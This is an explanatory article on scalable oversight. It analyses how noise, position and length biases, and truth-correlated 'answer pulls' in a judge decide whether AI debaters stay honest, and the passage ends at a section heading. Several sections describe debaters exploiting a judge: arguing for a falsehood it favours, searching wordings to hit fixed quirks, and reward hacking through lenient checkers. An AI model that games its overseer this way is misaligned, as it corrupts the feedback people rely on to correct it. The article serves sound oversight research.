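# Truth-correlated and truth-independent judge errors in debate and prover–verifier games

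## How debate and prover–verifier games depend on a judge

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work a person cannot check unaided. Two models argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the judge's verdict decides which model gets the reward. In a prover–verifier game, a single model, the prover, tries to convince a verifier of an answer. Both are approaches to scalable oversight, the search for ways a weaker supervisor can give accurate feedback to a stronger system.

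The judge, called the verifier in prover–verifier games, doesn't have to know the answer beforehand in either scheme. Training pushes the models toward whatever wins, so it is enough if true answers are easier to win with than false ones. A single mistaken verdict spoils one decision, but a mistake the judge keeps making also teaches the models what to argue for.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two players see a question and each state an answer, possibly the same one. The players then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, after which the judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each player maximises its own chance of winning. The debates take place during training. Once the models have learned to play well, a user can take the opening answer without a debate.

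Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to think of passports or survey every fact about the two places, because each player has a reason to raise the consideration that most hurts the other's case. In an idealised version, with a fast algorithm as the judge, Irving and colleagues prove that perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. The algorithm alone could settle only far easier problems. The proof assumes, however, that the judge gets the last, small step right.

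There is no proof for human judges, and the debate proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw in it. If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that training will settle on two players who both tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They call the claim empirical, meaning that it may hold in one setting and fail in another, and they also worry about judges who stick to their existing beliefs.

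"AI Safety via Debate" tested the idea on a small scale. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, an honest player and a lying player each committed to a digit, then took turns revealing three pixels each. The liar could try all nine false digits and won if any one of them succeeded. The honest player still won on 88.9% of the images, but this fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance. The result is encouraging, but the task was rather easy because the players could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them, whereas people in an ordinary argument can make false statements.

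*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) also points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw. Results with people are mixed, as one would expect from this. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed human judges debates on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, so they were still wrong more than four times in ten.

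Carro and colleagues think another result from the same experiments could challenge the 2018 claim itself. They had panels of model judges discuss a debate after reading it. In three-judge panels built from copies of one model, judges who held the correct answer in the minority abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while judges who held the wrong answer in the minority switched to the correct one only 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models and personas. These results are only indirect evidence about debate, because the judges were persuading each other and the debaters were not involved in the discussion.

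### Prover–verifier games

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) starts from a yes-or-no question. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, and the prover is rewarded when the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is correct. Their incentives therefore align when the true answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no".

Suppose the question is whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover sends a pair of coordinates, and the verifier looks at that spot. If there is a plus sign, the prover's best message is its true location, and the verifier says "yes". If there is none, the prover sends the location of the most plus-like patch it can find, the verifier looks, and the answer is "no". Anil and colleagues found that their networks learned this procedure without instruction. The verifier can trust the message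 because it can check it, and it never has to trust the prover. (The literature calls the two halves of this ideal completeness, which means that a good proof of a true "yes" exists and succeeds, and soundness, which means that no proof of a false one does.)

The outcome of a prover–verifier game depends on the order in which the players fix their strategies and on when they see the problem. Anil and colleagues compared eight versions that differ in these two ways, and a reliable checking procedure is a stable outcome in only three. If the prover has to commit first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information. In one of the three good versions, both players commit at the same time, and the game can also get stuck with a verifier that ignores the prover, because neither player can start a useful conversation alone.

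Later work moved from yes-or-no questions to mathematics problems, where the prover must supply both the answer and the reasoning. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), one model plays two roles. As the faithful translator, it rewrites a fixed solver's solution so that the verifier can check it, and as the sneaky translator, it writes a convincing case for a wrong answer. The verifier trains on both, with the true answers as labels. A debate judge is not normally trained this way. Irving and colleagues deliberately kept their judge fixed, because training it alongside the players assumes that somebody already knows the truth, and debate is meant to work when nobody does.

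### Best responses and honest equilibria

A best response is a strategy that a player cannot improve on, given what the other player is doing. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, so that nobody gains by changing course alone. For a debate, take a question with one true and one false answer and a judge who picks the true one 70% of the time when the debaters disagree. When they agree, each wins half the time. A debater then faces these odds:

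- Against an honest opponent, the true answer wins 50% of debates and the false answer wins 30%.
- Against a lying opponent, the true answer wins 70% and the false answer wins 50%.

Arguing for the true answer is the best response in both cases, so two honest debaters are in equilibrium. This honest equilibrium, in which neither debater gains by switching to a false answer, holds even though the judge is wrong 30% of the time when the debaters disagree. If the judge were right only 40% of the time, a debater defending the false answer would beat an honest opponent 60% of the time, and both debaters would end up defending it.

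At exactly 50%, nobody gains by switching to the false answer, so honest play is still an equilibrium, but so is every other combination, and nothing in training favors the truth. This is why Irving and colleagues hoped for the stronger property that *all* equilibria would be honest. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) made that hope precise. It splits a debate into an answering phase, in which both players pick answers simultaneously, and an argumentation phase, in which they defend them. Skilled players can work out in advance what each pair of answers would earn them in the argument, so the real decision is which answer to pick. The paper calls a debate "truth promoting" if optimal play never leads the judge to adopt an answer that deviates from the truth.

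### Who picks the answers

In the example above, the debaters chose their own answers, which many experiments don't allow. The same flaw in a judge has different effects in these two formats.

With assigned answers, the experimenter tells each debater what to defend. Carro and colleagues did this with two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. Researchers like the format because one debater always defends the truth and another always attacks it, which makes the judge's accuracy easy to measure. But it also prevents debaters from abandoning a losing answer. If the judge tends to favor some falsehood, accuracy drops, but the honest debater keeps defending the truth. These experiments can therefore show how often honesty would win, but not whether debaters would stay honest if they could choose their answers. Irving and colleagues assigned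 roles in their digit experiment because, if the honest player beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy for a player who is free to choose.

When debaters choose their own answers, as in the original proposal, neither has to lie, but neither has to tell the truth. If the judge favours a falsehood, both debaters can end up arguing for it, and the judge then hears no case for the true answer. There is some evidence that models respond to this kind of incentive. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), debaters that could pick their side tended to pick the one that suited the judge's assigned persona over the one they had favoured beforehand. The questions were subjective, so this shows that debaters adapt to the judge, not that they abandon an answer they know to be true.

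*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares "open debate", in which one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway and the other must oppose it, with "open consultancy", in which a single model picks an answer and argues for it unopposed. With open debate, judges were much better at noticing when the model had picked the wrong answer, but did slightly worse when it had picked the right one.

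The third format has a generator and a critic. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one player, Alice, solved a mathematics problem and another, Bob, criticised the solution. A weaker model then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes were in her favour, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. Under this rule Bob earns more from a verdict of "incorrect" even when the solution is perfect, so an honest equilibrium depends on Alice's incentives. A correct solution must be her best response to the strongest attack Bob can make. In the design tested in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic may agree with the proposer, and both can win. The critic made the judge's labels more accurate in three of five model pairings. These were the pairings in which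 the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong and the judge checked the critic's claims.

Two debaters with rival answers can swap places, so a judge who favours the last speaker need not favour any particular answer. A generator and critic have different jobs and cannot swap in the same way. If the critic always attacks and always speaks last, a judge who favours the last speaker also favours the verdict "incorrect". The prover in a yes-or-no game always argues for "yes", so a judge who favours the prover also favours that verdict.

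### Log-odds

Comparing such influences calls for a common scale, and probabilities are awkward for this because they run out at 0% and 100%. Log-odds do not. If the true answer wins with probability *p*, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The logistic function, written σ, turns log-odds back into a probability:

σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, log-odds of 1 mean about 73%, and log-odds of −1 mean about 27%. In the simplest model of a judge, separate influences on the verdict add up on this scale. If the arguments add 1 in favour of the true answer and the judge's preference for the other speaker's place in the speaking order subtracts 1, the sum is 0 and the judge has a 50% chance of choosing the true answer. Kim and Lee use the same conversion to turn the verifier's estimated probability that a solution is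 correct into a training reward.

### Wrong 30% of the time

A judge can make random errors, favor a particular seat, speaking order or long answer, or find one particular falsehood convincing. An overall error rate combines these errors, but players trying to win look for the ones they can exploit. In the digit experiment, the judge's mistakes on random pixels were spread fairly widely over the ten digits, but the lies that succeeded in debate were concentrated on 8 and 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this came from a quirk of their rules, which let players reveal only pixels that were part of the drawn digit. Even so, the lying players found a weakness that the average error rate did not show.

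*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes the general argument that repeating questions enough times will average out random noise in a human judge's answers but will not correct systematic errors. A judge who errs on only a small fraction of ordinary questions may still be unreliable in a debate, because trained debaters could steer the argument toward those questions. The post describes what could happen and offers no measurements.

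Two judges can both score 70% on a thousand-question accuracy test yet reward different behaviour from debaters. The first has a 30% chance of error on every question, independently at each reading. An honest debater therefore beats a liar 70% of the time on any question, so honesty is always the better strategy, and a majority vote over nine readings is right about 90% of the time. The second judge is always right on 700 questions and always picks a particular false answer on each of the other 300. On those 300, an honest debater always loses to an opponent who defends that answer, so debaters who are free to choose will both learn to defend it, and nine readings will all give the same wrong verdict.

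## Three kinds of judge error, defined exactly

What debaters learn from a judge depends on what the judge's errors follow, and log-odds make it possible to write this in one line. Take a question with one true and one false answer, and a debater defending each. The log-odds that the judge picks the true answer are

*m* + *s*·*b* − *δ*

The margin, *m*, is the advantage that the true answer gets from the content of the debate, for example because its defender exposes a contradiction. The position term, *b*, is the advantage the judge gives to one seat or speaking turn. The number *s* is +1 if the true answer has the favoured seat and −1 if the false answer has it. The answer pull, *δ*, is the advantage the judge gives to the false answer because of what it says. (If the judge leans toward the true answer for reasons that have nothing to do with the debate, *δ* is negative.)

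Suppose *m* is 1 and *b* is 0.5. With no answer pull, the true answer wins 82% of the time from the favoured seat and 62% of the time from the other. With an answer pull of 1.4, these figures fall to 52% and 29%, so across both seats the true answer loses more often than it wins.

The equation has no separate term for noise. We can model the judge as adding the three terms and a random amount that changes with each reading, then picking the true answer if the total is above zero. If the random amount follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero, the true answer wins with probability σ(*m* + *s*·*b* − *δ*). Doubling the noise halves the log-odds, which moves the probability closer to 50% but never past it. A judge with no noise always picks the true answer when the sum of the three terms is positive and never when it is negative.

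*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses similar equations for model judges, giving each pair of responses a preference θ and each judge a position bias β. The log-odds for response A are 2θ + 2β when A comes first and 2θ − 2β when it comes second. Adding the two and dividing by four gives θ, while subtracting the second from the first and dividing by four gives β. If the judge only sees the order with A first, a bias toward the first position can't be distinguished from a preference for A.

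If response A is the true answer, 2β is the position term *b* and 2θ is *m* − *δ*. θ therefore combines the force of the arguments with any pull toward a falsehood, and swapping the order of the responses can't separate them. Separating them requires a standard for how much the arguments should count. Kovařík and Carey describe an ideal judge who starts with the correct odds and updates on the evidence from each argument. When the arguments are statistically independent, their contributions add up in log-odds. They also suggest studying judges whose starting beliefs are wrong. If a judge starts too favourable to the false answer but weighs every argument correctly, the whole error is a constant shift in log-odds, which is the simplest kind of answer pull.

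### What each error stays attached to

The three kinds of error differ in what happens when the judge decides the same question again under changed conditions.

| Kind of error | What it stays attached to | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Nothing | Show the judge the same transcript again | The verdict varies and the errors favour neither side |
| Truth-independent bias | The seat, order, label, length or style | Exchange the presentation of the two sides | The advantage moves to the other answer |
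| Truth-correlated error | A particular false answer | Keep the answer and change everything else | The advantage stays with that answer |

The repeat test separates noise from the other two kinds of error, but it doesn't show whether a stable verdict is correct. A judge that always chose the first response would give the same verdict on every repeat. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 model judges at temperature 0, the setting at which a model picks its most likely output. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability, 0.992 out of 1, but also the largest position bias, with one position's share of wins 19 percentage points away from an even split.

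UK AISI treats a human judge as a function that maps each question to a probability distribution over answers. Noise is the spread of that distribution, and a systematic error occurs when most of the probability is on a wrong answer.

The swap test should be run with the repeat test, because noise can also change a verdict between two readings. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reversed the order of 1,120 answer pairs and found that between 25.3% and 76.2% of verdicts, depending on the model, did not reverse to match, but those percentages combine position bias with noise. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) used both tests on a model that compared pairs of items for political science studies. Replaying 493 identical requests gave the same winner 98.6% of the time, while exchanging the order changed the winner in 8.8% of cases in one study and 8.5% in another. Noise alone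 would have changed only about 1.4%, so the order must have caused most of the changes.

Another way to separate the two is to compare equal numbers of readings in rotated orders and in one fixed order, as *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) does with ten of each. Both sets average out noise, but only the rotated readings also balance the positions, so any difference between them comes from removing position bias.

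"Presentation" can cover several things. Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, distinguish the order in which the prompt lists the two candidates, the labels on the two sides, and which side speaks last. Each needs its own position term, and exchanging one may leave the others unchanged. Exchanging the speaking order is a bigger change than exchanging the candidates' order in the prompt, because debaters respond to what has already been said, so it may change *m* as well as *s*.

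The third test has no fixed procedure. One can bring in new debaters, ask them for different arguments, rewrite the speeches and swap the seats. If the same falsehood keeps its advantage, the judge probably has an answer pull. But the available evidence may instead be misleading enough to deceive a careful judge too, in which case *m* itself is negative. Debaters have the same incentive either way, because only the total decides who wins. The remedy may differ, since better evidence could fix a bad margin without reducing a judge's prejudice.

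### Familiar answers and the trouble with averages

A judge might tend to favor whichever answer sounds more familiar, on a set of questions where the familiar answer is true exactly half the time. Over the whole set, this preference is uncorrelated with truth, so it might seem as harmless as a preference for the first seat.

Suppose that *m* is 1 on every question and that the judge gives the familiar answer a bonus of 2. The true answer then wins 95% of debates when it is the familiar one and 27% when it is not, which averages 61% if the two cases are equally common. A judge who instead gives the bonus to the first seat, with seats drawn at random, also averages 61%. With this judge, the true answer has a 61% chance of winning on each question before the seats are drawn, whereas with the judge who favours familiarity, its chance is either 95% or 27%, depending on the question.

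Debaters see the question before they choose an answer. In Kovařík and Carey's formal model, each question is a separate game, and both players know the relevant facts before they answer. When a debater gets a question with a familiar false answer, the judge's excellent record on other questions doesn't affect the debater's chance of winning. If the opponent is honest, the false answer wins 73% of the time, so the debater will defend it. A model trained on many questions can exploit the judge this way only if it recognises the familiar false answer, but this is probably easy for a language model.

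By the definitions above, this judge has a truth-correlated error on every question, because its answer pull *δ* is 2 where the false answer is familiar and −2 where the true answer is. The error can still be independent of the truth on average, which requires only that *δ* average to zero over the set. The condition that matters to the debaters is independence on each question, which requires *δ* to be zero every time.

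Kovařík and Carey's two standards for a good debate differ in the same way. A debate is truth promoting in the worst case if optimal play stays within a set distance of the truth in every possible situation, and truth promoting in expectation if it stays within that distance on average. If debaters choose their own answers, the judge who favours familiarity will adopt a falsehood on half the questions, so its average error is one half, even though debate always fails on the worst questions.

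*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) shows how an average can hide strong leanings on individual questions. When GPT-4.1-mini judged 29 questions repeatedly, the first response won most of the verdicts on 17 of them, which is not significantly different from an even split. But on 24 of the questions, the verdicts significantly favored one position. The paper calls this position bias, although on any question where the order stays fixed, a preference for the answer itself would produce the same pattern.

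### Quirks that repeat

A model judge at temperature 0 can also make errors that look random. It may accept an argument, reject a paraphrase of it, and accept a second paraphrase, with no visible pattern. These errors are not noise if the judge gives the same verdict each time it reads the same text.

The difference matters once someone searches for wordings that win. Suppose each wording of an argument has its own fixed effect on the judge, and these effects are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. Someone who reads a random sample of transcripts would see errors in both directions and might mistake them for noise. But a debater who tries 100 wordings and keeps the best can expect a bonus of about 1.25. Against an honest opponent who hasn't searched, this turns the opponent's margin of 1 into −0.25, so the true answer wins 44% of the time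 instead of 73%.

If the judge's errors were real noise, the search would achieve nothing, because the best of 100 wordings would have scored well by luck and would have no advantage at the next reading. If both debaters search equally well, the bonuses from fixed quirks also cancel on average, though the debaters then compete over wording as well as arguments.

Such a quirk is truth-independent if the judge is impressed by a phrase that either side could use, because the other side can gain the same advantage by using it. The quirk is truth-correlated if the winning words make sense only in a case for one particular falsehood, because no other answer can benefit from them.

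Few real judges are perfectly deterministic. Even at temperature 0, the 16 judges whose consistency Norman and colleagues measured had an average test–retest reliability of 0.943 on one benchmark and 0.911 on a harder one. They also cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1. A quirk remains at higher temperatures because the judge still leans the same way on the same text, but a debater needs more attempts to find it.

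Ordinary transcripts are therefore a poor guide to how often a trained debater will encounter a quirk. But UK AISI notes that designers can at least collect the questions trained debaters send to the judge.

### A preference for length

In 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reported that all the model judges it tested could favor answers padded with repetitive lists, although GPT-4 did so much less often than the others. Length is part of an answer's presentation, so a preference for longer answers is usually a truth-independent bias. It can affect the verdict only when one side writes more than the other.

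In the equation, *s*·*b* becomes *c*·*d*, where *d* is how many more words the true side has written, in hundreds, and *c* is how much each extra hundred words adds to the log-odds. If both sides write the same amount, *d* is zero and the preference has no effect. If the true answer has the longer speech as often as the false one does, whatever the question, the bias is independent of truth. Suppose instead that the defender of the false answer always writes 300 words more. With *c* at 0.5 and *m* at 1, the log-odds for the true answer fall to −0.5, and it wins only 38% of the time. The judge hasn't changed, but its preference for length now has the same effect as an answer pull of 1.5.

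Swapping the seats would not reveal this. The long speech is still long when it comes second, so the advantage stays with the same answer and looks like a truth-correlated error. Finding the real cause requires swapping the lengths too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* did something close to this with human judges. It rewrote the arguments of either the guilty suspect's accuser or the innocent suspect's accuser at greater length and left the opponent's speeches unchanged. The estimate from this comparison favoured the longer side but was not statistically significant on its own.

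Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, which suggests that the problem has become smaller. They warn that they used only one set of judging instructions and one measure of length. The answers were also not written to exploit these judges, so the result doesn't show what would happen if debaters had a reason to pad their answers.

A word limit for both sides keeps *d* near zero, but it doesn't necessarily make the debate fair. Kovařík and Carey describe questions on which an honest debater must establish several facts, while the opponent only has to avoid helping. An opponent may also raise a misleading point that takes several replies to rebut. Honest debaters need more words on such questions, so a judge's preference for length could help them, and a strict limit would reduce *m*.

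### The side labelled "Pro"

Many debates have one side labelled "Pro", which argues for a claim, and another labelled "Con", which argues against it. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 leaned toward Pro in debates from the website debate.org, on a test set where each side had won half of the debates. The model still leaned toward Pro after they replaced the labels with randomly assigned letters or numbers and shuffled the order in which the prompt listed them. They suggest that the model may have something like confirmation bias, a tendency to agree with the proposition under discussion. The remaining lean was less obvious in GPT-4.

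Suppose a judge has such a lean and 80% of the claims put to it are true. Let *m* be 1 and let the Pro side have a bonus of 1.5. The true answer then wins 92% of the time on true claims but only 38% of the time on false ones. Overall accuracy is about 81%, compared with 73% for the same judge without the lean. Choosing judges by accuracy would therefore favor the biased one, even though it lets false claims win most of their debates.

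Rewording the claims shows whether the judge favours a role or an answer. When "The bridge is safe" becomes "The bridge is unsafe", the debater who argued Con now argues Pro, with the same answer and evidence. If the bonus still goes to Pro, it is a bias toward a presentation. If the judge favours the answer that the bridge is safe under both wordings, it has an answer pull. If nobody rewords the claims, a bias toward Pro has the same effect on each question as an answer pull, which is −1.5 when the claim is true and 1.5 when it is false.

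The original debate.org data have a similar confound, because the Con side won more of the debates and often spoke last. Always naming the last speaker as the winner matched the audience's vote 67.5% of the time, so a judge's bias toward the last speaker could easily be mistaken for skill. The audience's vote also records only who persuaded people, and it may itself be biased toward the last speaker.

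### When order matters more for a false answer

So far, *b* has been the same size whichever answer is in the favoured seat. It might instead be larger when the false answer is in that seat, for example because a confident false opening influences how the judge reads everything that follows.

Percentages can make an ordinary position term look like such an effect. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that position bias is most pronounced when the two responses are close in quality. A constant *b* predicts this pattern. If *b* is 0.5, switching positions moves an evenly matched answer from 38% to 62%, but it moves an answer with a margin of 3 only from 92% to 97%. Tests for differences in *b* should therefore use the log-odds scale.

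Suppose speaking first adds 0.2 to the log-odds of the true answer and 1.0 to those of the false one, and *m* is 0.5. The log-odds for the true answer are then 0.7 when it goes first and −0.5 when it goes second. A position term of 0.6 and an answer pull of 0.4 would produce the same two numbers, since 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.7 and 0.5 − 0.6 − 0.4 = −0.5. In general, if the favoured seat adds *b*₁ to the log-odds of the true answer and *b*₂ to those of the false one, comparing the two orders will give a position term of (*b*₁ + *b*₂)/2 and an apparent answer pull of (*b*₂ − *b*₁)/2.

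This interaction belongs to neither pure kind, because it appears only under a particular presentation but favours a particular answer. Comparing the two orders isn't enough to identify it. That requires a third presentation with no order, perhaps one in which the judge scores each side's case in a separate session. Without an order, an ordinary pull toward one answer should remain, while a pull caused by the interaction should disappear.

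Having the last word could have a similar effect. Kovařík and Carey point out that debaters can make bolder claims when they know the opponent can't reply. This probably helps a debater defending a falsehood more than one defending the truth. In their simplified model, if optimal play leads to different final beliefs under the two speaking orders, the worst-case error is at least half the distance between those beliefs. They conclude that a debate whose result depends strongly on who speaks first is probably far from promoting truth.

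Order effects can also vary between questions without following the truth. In *JEV versus LLMs*, swapping the order changed about the same share of verdicts in both studies, but the model leaned toward the second item in one and had almost no overall lean in the other. This suggests a separate *b* for each question. As long as the bonus on any one question is the same for both answers, the bias is still truth-independent.

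In the detective-story experiment in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 human judges were right 63% of the time when the guilty suspect's accuser spoke first and 41% of the time when that accuser spoke second. In log-odds, that is a position term of about 0.45 and an *m* − *δ* of less than 0.1. But the guilty suspect's accuser always spoke first in two of the four stories and always spoke second in the other two, so the gap could partly reflect which stories were easier. Among the judges who explained their choice, accuracy ranged from 29% to 72% depending on the story. Running each story in both orders would help to show how much of the gap comes from speaking first.

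## Which errors leave honesty an equilibrium

A judge can strongly favor one seat and still reward honesty, but a much weaker bias toward one false answer can make lying the better strategy. This is because the best strategy depends on each answer's payoff against the others.

In the game Kovařík and Carey describe, debaters choose answers and then argue. The judge carries out one check, such as comparing two restaurants' menus, and assigns zero-sum rewards. The answer of the debater with the higher reward becomes the outcome, and a coin toss settles ties. The judge is part of the rules, like the number of turns, rather than a player, so a judge's error matters only through the payoffs.

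### What each answer earns

Each pair of answers has a fixed value, which is the reward a debater can expect when both debaters argue as well as possible. If a coin flip decides who speaks first and the rules treat both debaters alike, swapping their answers swaps their expected rewards.

Two honest debaters each win half the time, so a debater gains by switching to a false answer only if that answer beats the true one more often than that. Honest play is therefore an equilibrium exactly when the true answer wins at least 50% of its debates against every false answer the rules allow.

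If the true answer wins *more* than 50% against every false answer, honest play is the only equilibrium. Each debater can secure 50% by telling the truth, and because the game is zero-sum, each wins exactly 50% in equilibrium. If one debater sometimes gave a false answer, the other could win more than 50% by being honest, so this would not be an equilibrium.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) requires both debaters to be honest when each plays a best response, and explains this to mean that no dishonest answer would earn more. If a false answer ties with the true one, the explanation still holds but the requirement fails, because a debater who gives the false answer is also playing a best response.

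### Noise

Suppose a judge reaches a verdict and then reverses it with probability ε, whatever the verdict was. A debater who would have won with probability *p* now wins if the verdict was favourable and stood, which has probability (1 − ε)*p*, or if it was unfavourable and the judge reversed it, which has probability ε(1 − *p*). The total is

ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*

With ε at 0.2, an answer that used to win 80% of the time wins 68%, and one that used to win 60% wins 56%. The first is still the better choice, but its advantage has fallen from 20 percentage points to 12. The noise multiplies every advantage by 1 − 2ε. If ε is above 0.5, this factor is negative, and the answer that used to win less often wins more often.

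As long as ε is below 0.5, the formula multiplies every win probability by the same positive number and then adds a constant. This is a positive affine transformation, which has long been known to leave all best responses and Nash equilibria unchanged. Noise of this kind therefore doesn't change which answer or arguments a debater should choose. *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) proves that no other way of adjusting the individual payoffs preserves best responses and equilibria in every game.

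It does make the better choice harder to find. A debater needs about three times as many debates to detect the 12-point gap as to detect the 20-point gap with the same reliability. With ε at 0.45, the two answers win 53% and 51% of the time, and the debater needs about 125 times as many debates as for the 20-point gap.

A losing debater benefits from noise, since an ε of 0.4 raises a 30% chance of winning to 46%. Kovařík and Carey therefore expect that debaters may complicate a debate on purpose, as losing players do in Go. But this kind of confusion can raise a false answer's chance of winning to at most 50%, so it gives nobody a reason to abandon the truth.

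The derivation assumes that the judge is equally likely to reverse either verdict. Suppose the true answer would win 70% of the time without reversals, but the judge reverses 40% of the verdicts in its favour and 10% of the verdicts against it. The true answer then wins 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45%, of the time, and honest play is no longer an equilibrium. These reversals vary between readings, but they favour a particular answer, so they also contain an answer pull.

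### An equilibrium that training may not find

When ε is exactly 0.5, the judge picks at random, and honest play is only one equilibrium among many. Training selects honesty only if the true answer earns more reward than the false ones, by a margin large enough to affect learning.

To calculate the size of this push for a question with two answers, suppose a share *x* of debaters are honest and the judge picks the true answer with probability *q* when the debaters disagree. An honest debater wins *x*/2 + (1 − *x*)*q* of its debates, and a dishonest one wins *x*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *x*)/2. The difference is *q* − 1/2 for any *x*, so the push toward honesty is just as strong when honest debaters are rare. If a strategy spreads in proportion to how much better than average it does, honesty takes 1/(1 − 2ε) times as long to spread with noise as without it, which is 1.7 times as long when ε is 0.2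 and ten times when ε is 0.45.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result for a single model that learns from a checker's marks. The result depends on *J*, the share of right answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, which equals 1 − 2ε if the checker flips every mark with probability ε. Training eliminates wrong answers if *J* is positive and right answers if it is negative. If *J* is zero, every mixture of right and wrong answers is an equilibrium, and the mixture changes only through chance variation in which answers the model samples. At *J* = 0.5, learning takes about twice as many steps as with a perfect checker. In the paper's experiments on Python programming, accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative.

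Their theory predicts that noise slows learning without changing where it ends, but training runs have to stop at some point. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the models Rad and colleagues trained at *J* = 0.3 scored between 14.6 and 16.0, compared with 20.8 for a model trained with a clean checker. The 14.6 came from runs in which most of the checker's errors were accepting wrong programs. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on decimal sums with a checker that randomly accepted 20% of wrong answers or randomly rejected 50% of right ones. Learning was slower, but the final results were mostly close to those with a perfect checker. These experiments support the derivation fairly well, though none of them involved two debaters.

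A tie can also affect only some of the wrong answers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied program tests that were too lenient but still separated right programs from wrong ones on average. The share of wrong programs that passed the tests fell in one of the three model families but stayed about the same in the other two, although the theory predicts that such programs should die out. One possible reason is that a wrong program that always passes gets the same reward as a right one, so training does not select against it.

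Irving and colleagues describe another way training might leave an honest equilibrium. Debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to answer lies because nobody tells any, and then lose to an opponent who happens to start lying. In our notation, the margin *m* falls when honest debaters are out of practice at answering lies.

The opposite problem can occur at the start of training. Suppose a skilled honest debater has a margin of 2 against a false answer with a pull of 1, and so wins 73% of the time. An unskilled one might have a margin of only 0.5 and win 38% of the time. Training then rewards the false answer, and the debaters may get so little practice at defending the truth that they never become skilled enough to win with it. The safety case sketch therefore also requires an honest equilibrium that debaters with realistic computing power can reach during training.

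### A bonus for the seat

Suppose a judge adds 10 percentage points to the win rate of the debater in one seat, whichever answer it defends. Two answers that would have won 80% and 60% of the time then win 90% and 70% in that seat, and 70% and 50% in the other. The gap is 20 points in both seats because a debater can't change seats by changing its answer. Adding a constant is also a positive affine transformation, so every equilibrium remains an equilibrium.

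The same is true of a judge who ignores the arguments in a fifth of all debates and names the first speaker. The first speaker's chances of 80% and 60% become 84% and 68%, and the second speaker's become 64% and 48%. The gap between the two answers shrinks from 20 points to 16 for both speakers, but the better answer still gives each of them the higher chance of winning.

In the log-odds model, the size of the bonus in percentage points varies. The table shows how often a debater wins against an honest opponent when the margin is 1 and the position term is 2.

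| Seat | Defending the true answer | Defending the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| No seat has a bonus | 50% | 27% |
| Favoured seat | 88% | 73% |
| Other seat | 12% | 5% |

Honesty is the better choice in every row. The debater's seat adds the same amount to the log-odds of both answers, so it can't change which is larger. Honest play is therefore an equilibrium for any *b*, provided that *m* is positive and each answer has a single best line of argument. But the advantage of honesty has fallen from 23 points to 15 in the favoured seat and 7 in the other, and when *b* is 5 it is about one point in the favoured seat and less than half a point in the other. Like noise, a strong position bias weakens the training incentive for honesty without removing the honest equilibrium.

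If the judge has no noise, the incentive to be honest disappears when *b* is larger than *m*, because the debater in the favoured seat always wins. Honesty is then only weakly optimal, meaning that lying neither helps nor hurts. Adding some noise to this judge would improve training, because the true answer would then win slightly more often than the false one from the same seat. The other way to restore the incentive is to raise *m* above *b*, for example with better evidence.

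### When debaters have to mix their tactics

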